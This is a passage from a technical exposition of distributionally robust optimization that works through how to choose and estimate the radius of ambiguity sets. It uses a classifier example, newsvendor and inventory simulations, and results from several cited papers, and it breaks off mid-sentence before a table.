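If hard cases rise to 10%, the deployment distribution has a chi-square divergence of 0.0526 from the test data, about 195 times the classifier's certificate radius. An analyst who wants to cover that change can fix the radius at 0.0526, however many cases she tests. A radius chosen so that the ball contains the deployment distributions she wants to guard against is a *shift radius*. Finding its value is a separate problem, so we assume for now that she knows the 10% figure.

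### The worst case around P

As the sample grows, a certificate with a shrinking radius approaches the expected loss under P. A certificate with a fixed radius r approaches the worst expected loss over all distributions within r of P, which is larger. If the deployment distribution lies within r of P, the expected loss in deployment cannot exceed this limit.

The analyst doesn't know P, so she has to estimate this worst case with the certificate around the sample. Sampling error is now the error in that estimate. For the classifier, the estimate is

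0.02 + √(0.0526 × 0.0196) = 0.052,

or 5.2%. The worst case rises with the failure rate, so she can get an upper confidence limit by replacing the observed 2% in the formula with its own 95% limit, 2.23%. The result is 5.6%.

| Test cases | Certificate at radius 2.71/n | Certificate at radius 0.0526 | 95% upper limit for the worst case around P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7% | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| 10,000 | 2.23% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
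| 1,000,000 | 2.02% | 5.2% | 5.25% |

As before, the table assumes a sample with the same proportions as P. More data bring the upper limit closer to 5.2%, but never down to 2%. Even without the correction for sampling error, the certificate almost certainly covers the 3% deployment failure rate. It would drop below 3% only if the test produced about 87 failures or fewer, eight standard deviations below the expected 200.

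With the Wasserstein distance, we can add the allowances for sampling error and deployment shift. If the sample is within s of P, and the deployment distribution is within r of P, then the deployment distribution is within r + s of the sample. But in high dimension, s shrinks very slowly as n grows. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by bounding the error in the worst-case loss instead of the distance between the sample and P, and that error is proportional to 1/√n.

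### A formula for any radius

The variance formula holds only while no case has a negative weight, and a shift radius can easily be too large for it. A more general formula covers every radius. Write (x)₊ for x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The certificate for a chi-square ball is then the minimum, over all numbers η, of

η + √(1 + r) × √(average of (loss − η)₊²).

The average can be over the sample or over P. Zhou and Liu prove a version for a whole family of f-divergences. (Their chi-square divergence includes the factor of ½, so they have 1 + 2r under the first root.)

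To see why this is an upper bound, let L be the likelihood ratio of some distribution Q in the ball. The average of L is 1, so for any η,

expected loss under Q = η + average of L × (loss − η) ≤ η + average of L × (loss − η)₊.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last average is at most the square root of the average of L² times the square root of the average of (loss − η)₊². The average of L² is 1 plus the divergence of Q, so it is at most 1 + r. The bound is exact when L is proportional to (loss − η)₊ and the divergence equals r.

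The number η is therefore a threshold. The worst-case distribution gives no weight to cases with losses below η and weights the others in proportion to how far their losses exceed it. Suppose a decision has losses of 0, 1, 2 and 5 in four equally likely cases. At r = 2, the best η is 1.38, the last two cases get weights of 15% and 85%, and the certificate is 4.56, compared with 4.65 from the variance formula. At r = 3, all the weight is on the last case and the certificate is 5, the largest loss.

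When r is small enough, η falls below the smallest loss and the formula reduces to the average plus √(r × variance). If the loss is convex in the decision, the formula is jointly convex in the decision and the threshold η, so an analyst can optimize both in a single minimization.

### The cost of covering one shift

The certificate of 5.2% is well above the classifier's 3% failure rate with 10% hard cases, because the ball of radius 0.0526 also contains many other distributions. The worst of them multiplies the weight of every failure by 2.6. If only the share of hard cases changed, it would have to reach 21% to produce as many failures.

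The variance of the loss shows where the excess comes from. Of the total of 0.0196, the difference between easy and hard cases accounts for only 0.0019. The rest is variation among cases of the same kind, some of which fail while others don't. If the ambiguity set allowed changes only in the mix of easy and hard cases, the certificate would be

0.02 + √(0.0526 × 0.0019) = 0.03,

which is exactly the deployment rate. The extra 2.2 points are the price of not knowing that only the mix will change.

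Limiting the likelihood ratio also gives a tighter bound here. The shift doubles the weight of hard cases and slightly lowers the weight of easy ones, so no ratio exceeds 2. No distribution within this limit can have a failure rate above 4%, twice the rate under P.

### Protecting groups that nobody has labeled

A fixed radius can also protect a group within the population. Zhou and Liu mention "latent heterogeneous subpopulations" among the shifts that DRO addresses, and they build on a 2021 paper by Duchi and Namkoong about learning with a fixed radius. The analyst only needs to know how small the group might be, not who belongs to it.

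Suppose a group makes up a share α of P, and consider the distribution of cases within the group. Its likelihood ratio is 1/α inside the group and 0 outside, so its chi-square divergence from P is

α × (1/α − 1)² + (1 − α) × 1 = 1/α − 1.

To cover a group that makes up 5% of the data, such as the hard cases, the radius must be 19. The certificate is then 0.02 + √(19 × 0.0196), or 63%, although the classifier fails on only 21% of hard cases.

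Much of this excess comes from the choice of distance. In the worst distribution in the ball, each failure has 31.5 times its original weight, but in a group that makes up 5% of P, no case can have more than 20 times its original weight. The alternative is to allow only likelihood ratios of at most 1/α, which gives exactly the distributions that can make up a share of at least α of P. The certificate is then the average loss on the worst α of cases, known in finance as the *conditional value-at-risk*. The classifier fails on 2% of all cases, so the worst 5% includes every failure, and the certificate is 2/5, or 40%.

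| What the bound covers | Bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| A rise to 10% hard cases, with nothing else changed | 3% |
| Any distribution with likelihood ratios of at most 2 | 4% |
| Any distribution in the chi-square ball of radius 0.0526 | 5.2% |
| The hard cases alone | 21% |
| Any group that makes up at least 5% of P | 40% |
| Any distribution in the chi-square ball of radius 19 | 63% |

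The 40% is correct under a very strict criterion, because the worst 5% of cases includes every failure, whether or not the failures have anything in common. In practice, users may care only about groups they can describe, such as patients at one hospital. Few such groups would contain nearly all of a classifier's failures.

### How much data a fixed radius needs

A large radius puts most of the weight on a few bad cases, so chance variation in their number affects the certificate more. The standard error is 0.14 percentage points for the classifier's failure rate, about 0.25 points for the certificate at radius 0.0526, and about 2.2 points for the certificate at radius 19.

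The theory also has to account for how the decision is selected. Zhou and Liu bound the *excess risk*, meaning the worst-case loss around P of the selected decision minus the smallest worst-case loss achieved by any decision. Their family of divergences has a parameter k, which is 2 for chi-square. The bound shrinks as n^(−1/(2k*)), where k* = k/(k − 1). For chi-square this is n^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. As k grows, the rate approaches n^(−1/2).

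The slow rate for chi-square comes from the square root in the formula for the certificate. An error of size e in an average near zero can change its square root by as much as √e, so an error of order 1/√n in the average could become an error of order n^(−1/4) in the root. This is too pessimistic for a single decision with a bounded loss, because when the average of (loss − η)₊² is close to zero, its sampling error is also small, and the error in the root remains of order 1/√n.

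According to Zhou and Liu, Duchi and Namkoong's 2021 paper measures the richness of the class of losses with *covering numbers*. A covering number counts how many losses are needed so that every other loss in the class is close to one of them everywhere. The approach fails for some simple classifiers. For example, suppose each classifier labels the points inside some interval 1 and all other points 0. Any two different intervals disagree at some point, where one classifier is right and the other is wrong, so their losses differ by 1 there. This means no finite set of losses includes one close to each of the others.

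Zhou and Liu instead use *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the losses in a class can match random plus and minus signs on the sample. It can be small even for a class with infinite covering numbers, but their worked examples (linear classifiers, kernel methods and small neural networks) still use covering numbers to bound it. In simulations with linear classifiers and 10% of the labels flipped, they report that the gap between training and worst-case performance grew with the number of features, and that penalizing large coefficients reduced the error.

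### Larger certificates, same decisions

So far the classifier has been fixed, and the radius has affected only the number that the analyst reports. One might expect DRO with a larger radius to select a more robust classifier as well, but when the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, it does not. Hu and colleagues established this in 2018 for f-divergence balls. For chi-square, the proof takes one line: the certificate

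p + √(r × p(1 − p))

depends on the classifier only through its failure rate p on the sample, and rises with p until it reaches 100%. The classifier with the lowest average loss therefore has the lowest certificate at every radius, apart from ties at 100%.

This can lead to a poor choice. Suppose a second classifier fails on 2.2% of cases, whether easy or hard. At radius 0.0526, its certificate is 5.6%, compared with 5.2% for the first classifier, so DRO selects the first. If hard cases rise to 10%, the first classifier fails 3% of the time and the second still fails 2.2% of the time. The ball contains the deployment distribution and the certificate is valid, but DRO has picked the worse classifier for deployment. An ambiguity set that allowed changes only in the mix would give certificates of 3% and 2.2%, so DRO would select the second classifier.

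Training algorithms usually minimize a loss that varies with the size of the error, such as the hinge loss in Zhou and Liu's simulations. With such a loss, DRO can change the classifier, because two classifiers with the same average loss may have different loss variances.

Wasserstein balls can also leave decisions unchanged. In the *newsvendor problem*, a seller orders stock before knowing demand. In Guo's version, each unsold unit costs 1 and each unit of unmet demand costs 4. If demand has no upper limit, a radius of r adds 4r to the certificate of every order (the radius times the steepness of the loss, as before), so the best order stays the same.

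Guo's experiments confirm this. In each of the 100 combinations used to compare seven candidate radii, all seven led to the same order. On 25,000 test problems, three rules for setting the radius produced average radii of 9.96, 9.98 and 26.56, but all three had an average regret (the extra cost compared with the best possible order) of 1.2223. The largest radius raised the certificate by about 66 more than the smallest did, without changing any order.

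### DRO as training on reweighted data

Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, explain more generally what DRO can change. When the ambiguity set consists of a few distributions, such as one for each group of users, any solution of the DRO problem is a point where the average loss over some mixture of them has zero gradient with respect to the model's parameters. If no mixture did, a small change to the parameters would lower the loss on every distribution at once, including the worst, so the model would not be a solution.

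For convex losses, a stationary point of the average loss on the mixture is a minimum, so solving the DRO problem amounts to ordinary training on a weighted dataset, with weights determined by the choice of ambiguity set. For other losses, the point may even be a maximum.

Słowik and Bottou illustrate the effect with a linear classifier and two groups. With ordinary training, the classifier was correct on 97% of the majority but only 58% of the minority. With DRO, it was correct on 83% and 82%. At these rates, DRO gives higher overall accuracy only if the minority makes up more than about 37% of deployment cases. Below that share, someone who cares about the worse-off group might still accept DRO's lower average.

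They also warn that some groups are harder than others for any model. Suppose every possible classifier fails on at least 20% of the hard cases in our example. Minimizing the worst group's failure rate would then reduce accuracy on easy cases to lower the failure rate on hard ones by at most one percentage point. One remedy is to subtract from each group's loss the lowest loss that a model trained for that group alone could achieve. Such corrections are hard to set properly, and Słowik and Bottou argue that DRO moves important parts of the problem into these choices instead of solving them.

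Reweighting has little effect on a model that fits every training case almost perfectly, as large neural networks often can. If all the losses are nearly zero, so is every weighted average of them. Słowik and Bottou cite experiments in which reweighting did not improve the average error of such networks. In other experiments they cite, DRO helped the worst group only with strong regularization, which stops the network from fitting every case. With regularization, simply rebalancing the groups sometimes worked as well as DRO.

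### A bound on excess loss in deployment

A certificate limits the loss of a decision but doesn't show whether another decision would have done better. Experimenters often compare methods by their performance in a changed environment, as Wang, Liu, Cui and Namkoong do for tabular data in *Rethinking distribution shifts* (2026). Li and colleagues note that theory has mostly addressed either the loss under P or the worst loss over the ball. They bound the excess loss in deployment itself: the expected loss of the decision that DRO selects minus the smallest that any decision could achieve there. The result has the same form as their bound for ERM, with the same difference in best achievable losses and a statistical error of order 1/√n that does not depend on r. For a Wasserstein ball of radius r, two terms replace the shift term, L × W(P, deployment):

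- L × the part of the shift beyond the ball, which is W(P, deployment) − r, or zero if the radius is at least as large as the shift;
- a *regularization penalty*, calculated for the decision that is best under P, as its worst expected loss within r of P minus its expected loss under P.

As before, L is the greatest steepness of the loss. Compared with ERM, a radius r smaller than the shift reduces the first term by L × r but adds a penalty of up to L × r. The bound improves only if the penalty is less than L × r, which requires the loss of the best decision under P to be less steep than L over the relevant range. Once r exceeds the shift, increasing it only adds to the penalty.

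In the newsvendor problem, the same steep cost of unmet demand applies to every order. If demand can vary widely, the penalty is close to L × r and almost cancels the benefit. This agrees with Guo's finding that the radius had no effect on the orders.

The bound is more useful for understanding this trade-off than for calculating a limit. One part of the statistical error is 72 × L × D/√n, where D is the largest possible distance between two cases. If L and D are both 1 and losses range from 0 to 1, this part alone is 0.72 with 10,000 cases.

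### An example where the radius has no useful setting

Li and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with the loss |1 − xz|, where the decision x lies between 0 and 1 and each case is a number z. Under P, z is always 1, so there is no sampling error. ERM chooses x = 1, which gives zero loss.

The worst expected loss within a Wasserstein distance r of P is 1 − x + rx. When r is less than 1, this decreases as x increases, so DRO also chooses x = 1. When r is greater than 1, it increases with x, so DRO chooses x = 0, which has a loss of 1 in every case. A value of x between 0 and 1 is optimal only when r is exactly 1, where all decisions tie.

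Robust satisficing, which sets a target loss instead of a radius, can select an intermediate decision. With a target of 0.6 above the lowest average loss, it chooses x = 0.4. If z always equals a in deployment, the losses are:

| Value of a | ERM, and DRO with r below 1 | Robust satisficing with tolerance 0.6 | DRO with r above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1 (no shift) | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
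| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 1 |

If a = 1.5, the shift has size 0.5. A radius of 0.5 covers it, and the certificate of 0.5 is exact, but the decision is the same as without DRO. Choosing x = 2/3 would have given no loss. DRO does not select it because the ball also contains a fall to a = 0.5, where x = 2/3 has a larger loss than x = 1. Robust satisficing does better for upward shifts in this example but worse for downward shifts, and its loss is 0.6 if nothing changes.

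### Simulated orders for two products

Li and colleagues also simulate a newsvendor with two products. Since an unrestricted Wasserstein ball would not change the order quantities, they allow only shifts in average demand. The radius limits their size. Demand for each product is normal with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2. An unsold unit costs 1, while a unit of unmet demand costs 3 for product 1 and 5 for product 2. The seller can order at most 105 units in total.

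One can calculate the orders from these settings if the sample means are exactly 50. ERM orders about 51.3 units of product 1 and 51.9 of product 2. With a radius of 16, DRO orders 47.9 and 57.1, using scarce capacity for the product with the more expensive shortages. With a radius of 64, it orders 26.5 and 78.5. The expected costs are:

| Average demand in deployment | ERM | DRO, radius 16 | DRO, radius 64 |
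|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 | 14 | 99 |
| Product 2 rises by 16 | 73 | 51 | 83 |
| Product 1 rises by 16 | 47 | 61 | 147 |
| Product 2 falls by 16 | 20 | 30 | 115 |
| Worst shift of size 16 | 80 | 64 | 149 |

With the correct radius, DRO reduces the worst cost from 80 to 64, as intended. But its cost is higher than ERM's when product 1 becomes more popular, when demand for product 2 falls, or when nothing changes. With a radius four times too large, DRO does worse than ERM in every row, even though the ball contains all of these shifts.

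Li and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They drew 500 random directions for shifts of known size and set the radius to that size. DRO did better than ERM when demand for product 2 rose and could do worse when demand rose mainly for product 1. The gains were larger than the losses, and the advantage increased with the size of the shift. Robust satisficing did worse than ERM overall.

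They then assumed that the seller knows the direction of the shift but not its size. The true size was 16, and the assumed sizes ranged from one third of that to four times that. When demand rose mainly for product 2 and the assumed size was far too small, both robust methods could improve on ERM, and robust satisficing could outperform DRO. When demand rose mainly for product 1, both methods did worse as the assumed size grew.

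### Simulated orders for ten stores

In a larger simulation, Li and colleagues consider ten stores that order stock before they know the demand. A store that runs short can receive stock from another store or place an emergency order at 30 per unit. Demand at each store has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of about 7. In deployment, demand across the ten stores shifts upward by a Euclidean distance of 4. If all stores share the increase equally, each store's demand rises by only about 1.3 units, much less than the standard deviation.

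ERM orders too little after such a shift. When the analyst underestimates the size of the shift, both robust methods generally reduce total costs compared with ERM, and robust satisficing costs less than DRO if the underestimate is large. The outcome of overestimating it depends on the price of the initial order:

- At 5 per unit, DRO quickly buys so much stock that it hardly needs emergency orders. Enlarging the radius further brings almost no savings, and the total cost becomes substantially higher than for ERM or robust satisficing.
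- At 20 per unit, excess stock is more expensive and DRO orders more cautiously. It can then cost less than robust satisficing.

The same radius can therefore be reasonable at one price and wasteful at another, even though the possible shift in demand is the same. Li and colleagues got broadly similar results when they repeated the experiment with a shift of size 3.

### Fixed radii under unexpected conditions

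In these simulations, the analyst knows either the size or the direction of the shift. Guo tested what happens when conditions differ from those used to set the radius. Guo used a conditional model to predict the distribution for each new task from the task's observed features, then placed the ball around that prediction. Guo calibrated the radius on earlier tasks so that the ball would contain the true distribution about 95% of the time.

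Under familiar conditions, the ball contained the true distribution in 94.7% of 1,000 tasks, by an approximate measure of distance. The rate fell to 91.0% when the features took unusually low values and to 76.2% when they took unusually high values. When Guo deliberately gave the model the wrong form, only 19.4% of the balls contained the true distribution. An additional safety margin raised that figure to 33.2%.

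A simpler method, which ignored the features and centered the ball on past observations, achieved about 95% for both unusually low and high values. It dropped to 68.9% when the conditional model had the wrong form. A more sophisticated center made the ball smaller but left less room for the model's errors.

Guo also followed a single sequence of 1,500 periods with one abrupt change and several gradual ones. Under a fixed calibration rule, the ball contained the true distribution in only 59% of periods, and coverage never recovered after the abrupt change. Coverage reached 95% under a rule that widened the ball after misses.

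## How the size of a deployment shift can be estimated or bounded

The radius of 0.0526 assumes the analyst knows that hard cases will rise to 10%. She cannot get that figure from her 10,000 test cases.

### Why training data are not enough

*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes deployment as a mixture. A share ε of the cases comes from an unknown distribution R, and the rest come from P:

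deployment = (1 − ε) × P + ε × R.

The training data come only from P whatever the value of ε, so without strong further assumptions they cannot be used to distinguish an ε of 0 from one of 5% or 50%. The paper therefore treats ε as a "robustness budget" that the user tunes on validation cases. If those cases also come from P, the tuning selects the budget that works best under P.

With enough cases from deployment, the analyst could estimate ε. The smallest ε that fits is 1 minus the smallest ratio between a case's probability in deployment and its probability under P. In the classifier example, easy cases fall from 95% to 90%, a ratio of 0.947, so ε is 5.3%. Deployment is then 94.7% cases drawn from P and 5.3% additional hard cases. The paper includes a formula of this kind for completeness, but its method does not require a sample from deployment.

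In *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information* (2021), Sutter, Krause and Kuhn call learning "hopeless" in general when the shift from the training data is arbitrary and unknown. They add that people often know something about the shift, such as how the patients in a medical study differ from the general population. According to Guo, learning a radius from examples requires simulated problems with known distributions, repeated environments, or an observable substitute for the true distance whose error one can control.

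### Adding radii under the Wasserstein distance

If the analyst has a credible limit on the shift in Wasserstein distance, she can add it to the radius for sampling error. For example, the readings of the sensor described earlier are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a sample of 10,000 readings is within 0.014 of P with 95% confidence. If the manufacturer guarantees that the sensor will drift by at most 0.1, the deployment distribution is within 0.114 of the sample, also with 95% confidence.

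The 95% confidence level applies only to the 0.014 allowance for sampling error. The drift limit is an assumption, and if the sensor drifts by 0.3, the guarantee no longer applies at any confidence level. More readings reduce only the sampling allowance, so even with a million readings the total radius is 0.1014.

If the drift limit is an estimate with a 5% chance of being too low, the two chances of error add up, and the total radius holds with at least 90% probability. Guo proves a rule of this form for a predictive model that the analyst approximates with a finite set of simulated scenarios, so the radius must allow for both the model's error and the simulation error. In Guo's inventory experiments, an ambiguity set whose radius allowed only for the model's error contained the true distribution 87.5% of the time when there were as many scenarios as observations. With ten times as many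 scenarios, the figure was 94.2%, slightly below the 95% target.

*Data-Driven Distributionally Robust System Level Synthesis* (Micheli, Tsiamis and Lygeros, 2024) applies the same addition to the control of machines. An engineer uses recordings of a system and an approximate model of its dynamics to predict how the system will behave under a new controller. The prediction can be wrong because the model is inaccurate or because the recordings contain too few random disturbances. The new controller itself also causes a shift, because it changes the states the system passes through.

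They assume a limit on the model's error and use the concentration bound of Fournier and Guillin for the disturbances. The failure probability in their guarantee comes entirely from the disturbances. (If the engineer estimates the model from data, its error limit holds only with some probability too.) A simplified version of their radius is

[γ/(1 − γ)] × D + [1/(1 − γ)] × κ × S.

Here D is the average distance between the predicted and recorded trajectories, κ is the sampling error in the disturbances, and S measures how strongly the controlled system responds to disturbances. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and must exceed the model's error limit multiplied by S.

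With γ = 0.2, the radius is D/4 + 1.25 × κS. Unlimited data would eliminate the sampling term but leave D/4. The engineer can reduce that remainder by using a better model or a controller that keeps the system close to the recorded trajectories. The factor of 1.25 also shows that the allowances can interact, because here an inaccurate model amplifies the sampling error.

### Why chi-square radii do not add

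The addition relies on the triangle inequality: the direct distance between two distributions is never longer than a route through a third. The chi-square divergence violates it. Suppose the share of hard cases doubles from 5% to 10%, then doubles again to 20%, with nothing else changing:

| Change in the share of hard cases | Chi-square divergence |
|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 0.053 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.111 |
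| 5% to 20% directly | 0.474 |

The divergences for the two steps add up to 0.164, about a third of the direct divergence. Taking square roots does not fix this, since 0.23 + 0.33 is still less than 0.69. If P is continuous, its divergence from the sample is infinite, so there is no finite sampling-error radius to add.

The analyst can instead fix the shift radius around P and put a confidence limit on the worst case within it. For the classifier, this limit was 5.6% at a radius of 0.0526. As with the sensor, the 95% confidence covers only the sampling of the test cases. If she estimated the radius separately, she would have to add the probability that it is too small.

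### Partial knowledge of the new conditions

An analyst may have no data from deployment but still know one fact about it. Sutter and colleagues give the example of a heart disease study in which older men are overrepresented. The researchers cannot sample the general population, but they know its average age is between 40 and 45. Among all distributions with an average age in that range, their method picks the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the training distribution. It then draws a ball around the corresponding reweighting of the sample to allow for sampling error.

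If the classifier's analyst knows that 10% of deployment cases will be hard, this method doubles the weight of the hard cases and slightly reduces the weight of the easy ones. The estimated failure rate is then 3%, with a standard error of 0.20 percentage points because the estimate relies heavily on only 500 hard cases. The 95% upper limit of 3.3% is much lower than 5.6% because she has specified what will change as well as by how much.

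But the method treats the closest distribution that fits the facts as the true one. If she knows only that the share of hard cases will be between 8% and 12%, the method uses 8%, the value closest to the test, and gives a failure rate of 2.6%. At 12%, the rate would be 3.4%. Similarly, if demand is forecast to fall by at least 10%, the method uses a fall of exactly 10%. The ball around the estimated distribution shrinks as the sample grows, so it does not protect against the rest of the range. A cautious analyst should use the worst value in the range instead.

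Sutter and colleagues show that this method can represent any shift that only changes the probabilities of cases that were already possible. However, representing an arbitrary shift of this kind exactly requires the likelihood ratio between the original and deployment distributions, which the practitioner does not know.

### Differences between past sites or periods

Another approach is to measure how much conditions have varied before. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) present a method that depends on an estimate of the expected future shift. The method produces a set of possible answers that should contain the right one with a stated probability, even after a shift of the estimated size. They prove that their estimators are consistent and test them on several large datasets, including new versions of established image benchmarks.

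Past variation can also give a radius with a simple guarantee. Suppose the analyst has records for 19 earlier months, and the share of hard cases peaked at 10%. If next month is *exchangeable* with those months, meaning that every ordering of the 20 is equally likely, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of setting a new record. A radius of 0.0526 then contains next month's mix with at least 95% probability. (It also contains every decrease, down to no hard cases at all.)

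Guo proves the general version. With T past tasks and a 95% target, the radius is the distance in position 0.95 × (T + 1), rounded up, when the distances are ranked from smallest to largest. For T = 19, that is the largest distance. For T = 12, the formula gives position 13, but there are only 12 distances, so the radius has to be infinite. This happened in Guo's study of real portfolios, which had only 12 past periods for calibration. Twelve periods would have been enough for a 90% target.

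The stated probability is also an average over tasks. In Guo's inventory experiments, the calibrated balls contained the true distribution 95.5% of the time overall, but this rate ranged from 84.4% to 98.3% across combinations of demand distribution and sample size. A user who always faces the most difficult combination would therefore get less protection than the overall rate implies.

Exchangeability is a strong assumption. It rules out trends, such as a steady increase in hard cases, and changes that make next month unlike any before it, such as a product launch or a new supplier. Nineteen months also provide little evidence about events that happen once a decade.

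Each past month is only a sample, so the observed shares also contain sampling error. With 300 cases a month and a constant share of 5%, the highest of 19 observed shares would typically be around 7%. Finer categories make this worse. The average chi-square divergence of a sample from the distribution it was drawn from is the number of categories minus 1, divided by the sample size. For 21 categories and 300 cases, that is 0.067, which is more than the 0.0526 that the analyst wants to detect, so she could easily mistake noise for a large shift.

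The Wasserstein distance has the same problem in high dimension. In the ten-dimensional cube example, two independent samples of 10,000 from the same distribution would be at least 0.33 apart on average. It is therefore better to compare past periods on a few characteristics that matter for the loss than on everything in the records.

### Simulated shifts from a single sample

Analysts who have only one dataset sometimes imitate a shift by splitting it unevenly. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that people often choose the radius by rule of thumb or even arbitrarily, and proposes using such a split instead. The method arranges the cases along a line so that similar ones tend to be close together. Within each group, it holds out the top fifth and the bottom fifth in turn and trains on the rest. It then selects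 the radius that gives the highest accuracy on minority groups in the held-out fifths.

Unlike random cross-validation, this kind of split tests the model on cases that differ systematically from its training cases. But the designer sets the size of the difference by choosing what fraction to hold out. Any fifth of a group has a chi-square divergence of 1/0.2 − 1, or 4, from the whole group, whatever the dataset, and any tenth has a divergence of 9. The resulting radius suits the kind of shift that the split creates, so the user still needs a reason to expect that kind of shift in deployment.

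### Measured shift as a guide to unmeasured shift

Measuring how the inputs have changed often takes less work than checking whether the system still gets them right. Statisticians call a change in the distribution of inputs *covariate shift*. The relationship between inputs and outcomes may also change, which can be detected only by checking the outcomes. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) examines the predictive role of covariate shift in generalizing an effect from one setting to another.

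In the classifier example, the analyst might see from unlabeled deployment cases that the share of hard ones has risen to 10%, a divergence of 0.0526. She doesn't know whether the failure rates of 1% on easy cases and 21% on hard cases have changed. Suppose that at earlier sites, where somebody checked the outcomes, the divergence of the outcomes within each kind of case was never larger than the divergence of the mix. She could then allow for a divergence of up to 0.0526 within each kind:

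- easy cases: 0.01 + √(0.0526 × 0.0099) = 3.3%;
- hard cases: 0.21 + √(0.0526 × 0.1659) = 30.3%.

With 10% hard cases, the overall bound is 0.90 × 3.3% + 0.10 × 30.3%, or 6.0%. If the earlier sites support a limit only a quarter as large, the bound is 4.5%. If the failure rates do not change at all, it is 3%. (These figures leave out sampling error.)

The bound therefore depends heavily on the ratio between the two kinds of shift, and the analyst has to assume that this ratio carries over to the new site. That assumption might be reasonable if the same causes drive both shifts, as when a hospital with older patients also records symptoms differently. It fails when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes without a matching change in the inputs. If fraudsters learn to make fraudulent orders look like ordinary ones, the inputs may hardly change while the failure rate rises sharply.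 A radius proportional to the covariate shift would then be close to zero.

### Data from the target population

The best evidence about deployment is a sample from it. The analyst then has an ordinary sampling problem again, although usually with far fewer cases. Suppose she obtains 300 deployment cases, of which 30 are hard and 9 are failures:

| What she records for the 300 cases | What she has to assume | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
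|---|---|---|
| Whether the classifier failed | The cases are a random sample from deployment | 5.2% |
| Only whether each case is easy or hard | In addition, the failure rate for each kind of case has not changed | 3.7% |

Sorting the cases gives a tighter limit because it lets her reuse the original test results for each kind. To get the limit down to 3.7% by checking outcomes alone, she would need about 1,800 cases. But the tighter limit depends on an assumption that sorting cannot test, whereas checking outcomes would reveal any change in the overall rate, given enough cases.

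Target data can also improve the center and shape of the ball. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* starts from a model that predicts a full distribution for each outcome, such as the demand for electricity. For each calibration case, the method computes the model's predicted probability of an outcome at or below the observed one. If the model is right, these probabilities are evenly spread between 0 and 1.

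For example, suppose the model predicts that demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. In the new region, half of the outcomes are below 71, so the model's median of 50 is too low. The method maps 50 to 71 and corrects other points similarly. It applies the same mapping to every distribution in the ball and measures distances on the corrected scale.

After the correction, the radius only has to cover the error in the estimated correction and the error from using a finite number of simulated scenarios. Refitting a model of the wrong form would instead leave a systematic error that no amount of data removes. The proof requires independent calibration cases that were not used to fit the model, a single numerical outcome within known limits, and a bound on the error of the correction. The result covers only the population that the calibration cases came from.

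When target data are scarce, an analyst can combine them with the original sample. Blanchet and colleagues review two ways of doing this that Taskesen and others considered. One centers the ball on a mixture of the two samples. The other draws a ball around each sample and keeps only the distributions that lie in both balls.

Suppose past experience puts the share of hard cases at no more than 10%, and 12 of 100 sampled deployment cases are hard. The sample gives a 95% interval of about 5.6% to 18.4%, so only shares between 5.6% and 10% satisfy both conditions. This combined range is narrower than either original range, but it is valid only if both of them are correct. If the two ranges did not overlap, at least one of them would have to be wrong.

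### Forward-looking indicators

Other people's forecasts sometimes contain information that past data lack. For instance, the price of a stock option depends on how much traders expect the stock's price to move. The *implied volatility* calculated from option prices reflects that expectation.

Blanchet and colleagues describe a portfolio method that uses implied volatility to shape a ball based on transport cost. The transport cost of moving an observed return is the squared distance multiplied by the ratio of the average implied volatility to that return's implied volatility. If a return's implied volatility is twice the average, this ratio is one half, so the return can move 41% further for the same transport cost. The worst case therefore concentrates on returns for which market prices imply high uncertainty.

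This changes which shifts fit inside the ball, but the investor still has to set the total budget. The method also assumes that the market's view is informative. Option prices include what traders will pay for protection, so implied volatility is not a pure forecast. It also cannot reflect a risk that nobody in the market has noticed.

Most systems have no equivalent of an options market. A company might instead base its estimate on planned changes, such as expansion into a new region, and a judgment about how much they could matter. Blanchet and colleagues point out that choosing the radius for an unknown shift is "not purely a statistical problem", since it also depends on how much risk the decision-maker will accept.

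### What happens when calibration conditions change

Estimates based on past tasks are reliable only to the extent that future tasks resemble past ones. In Guo's experiments with a conditional model, approximate coverage was close to the 95% target under familiar conditions but fell to 76.2% when feature values were unusually high and to 19.4% when the model had the wrong form.

An extra safety margin restored coverage to 95.6% for the unusually high features but helped far less with the misspecified model. A fixed margin can compensate for moderate extrapolation, but it has to be much larger when the center of the ball is wrong. Across all four conditions, the simpler method that ignored the features had higher coverage, at 88.8% compared with 70.3%, and its decisions had about 9% less regret on average.

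If outcomes keep arriving, the analyst can keep adjusting the radius. A typical adaptive rule with a 95% target raises its confidence level after a miss by 19 times as much as it lowers it after a success, so the adjustments balance when 1 period in 20 is a miss. In Guo's sequence of 1,500 periods, a fixed calibration covered only 59%, while an adaptive rule and a rule that gave more weight to recent observations both reached about 95%.

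These rules react to a shift after it has begun. The adaptive rule took 123 observations to recover from the abrupt change, and the weighted rule took 292. An average of 95% over 1,500 periods allows 75 misses, which could all occur in a row just after a change. That may be acceptable for a shop that reorders stock every day, but not for a system whose first few failures could cause serious harm. The method also requires feedback after each period, which is not available if outcomes take years to appear.

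### The largest tolerable shift

When none of this evidence is credible, the analyst can instead calculate how large a shift the system could withstand. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (Namkoong, Ma and Glynn, 2022) defines a system's *stability* as the smallest change in its environment that pushes its performance past a permissible limit. The analyst has to specify an acceptable level of performance, which is usually easier than specifying a plausible chi-square divergence.

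Suppose the classifier may fail on at most 4% of cases. Ignoring sampling error, the certificate reaches 4% when

0.02 + √(r × 0.0196) = 0.04,

so the largest tolerable radius is r = 0.02²/0.0196 = 0.0204. If only the share of hard cases changes, the ball extends to a share of 8.1%. The same calculation for other limits gives:

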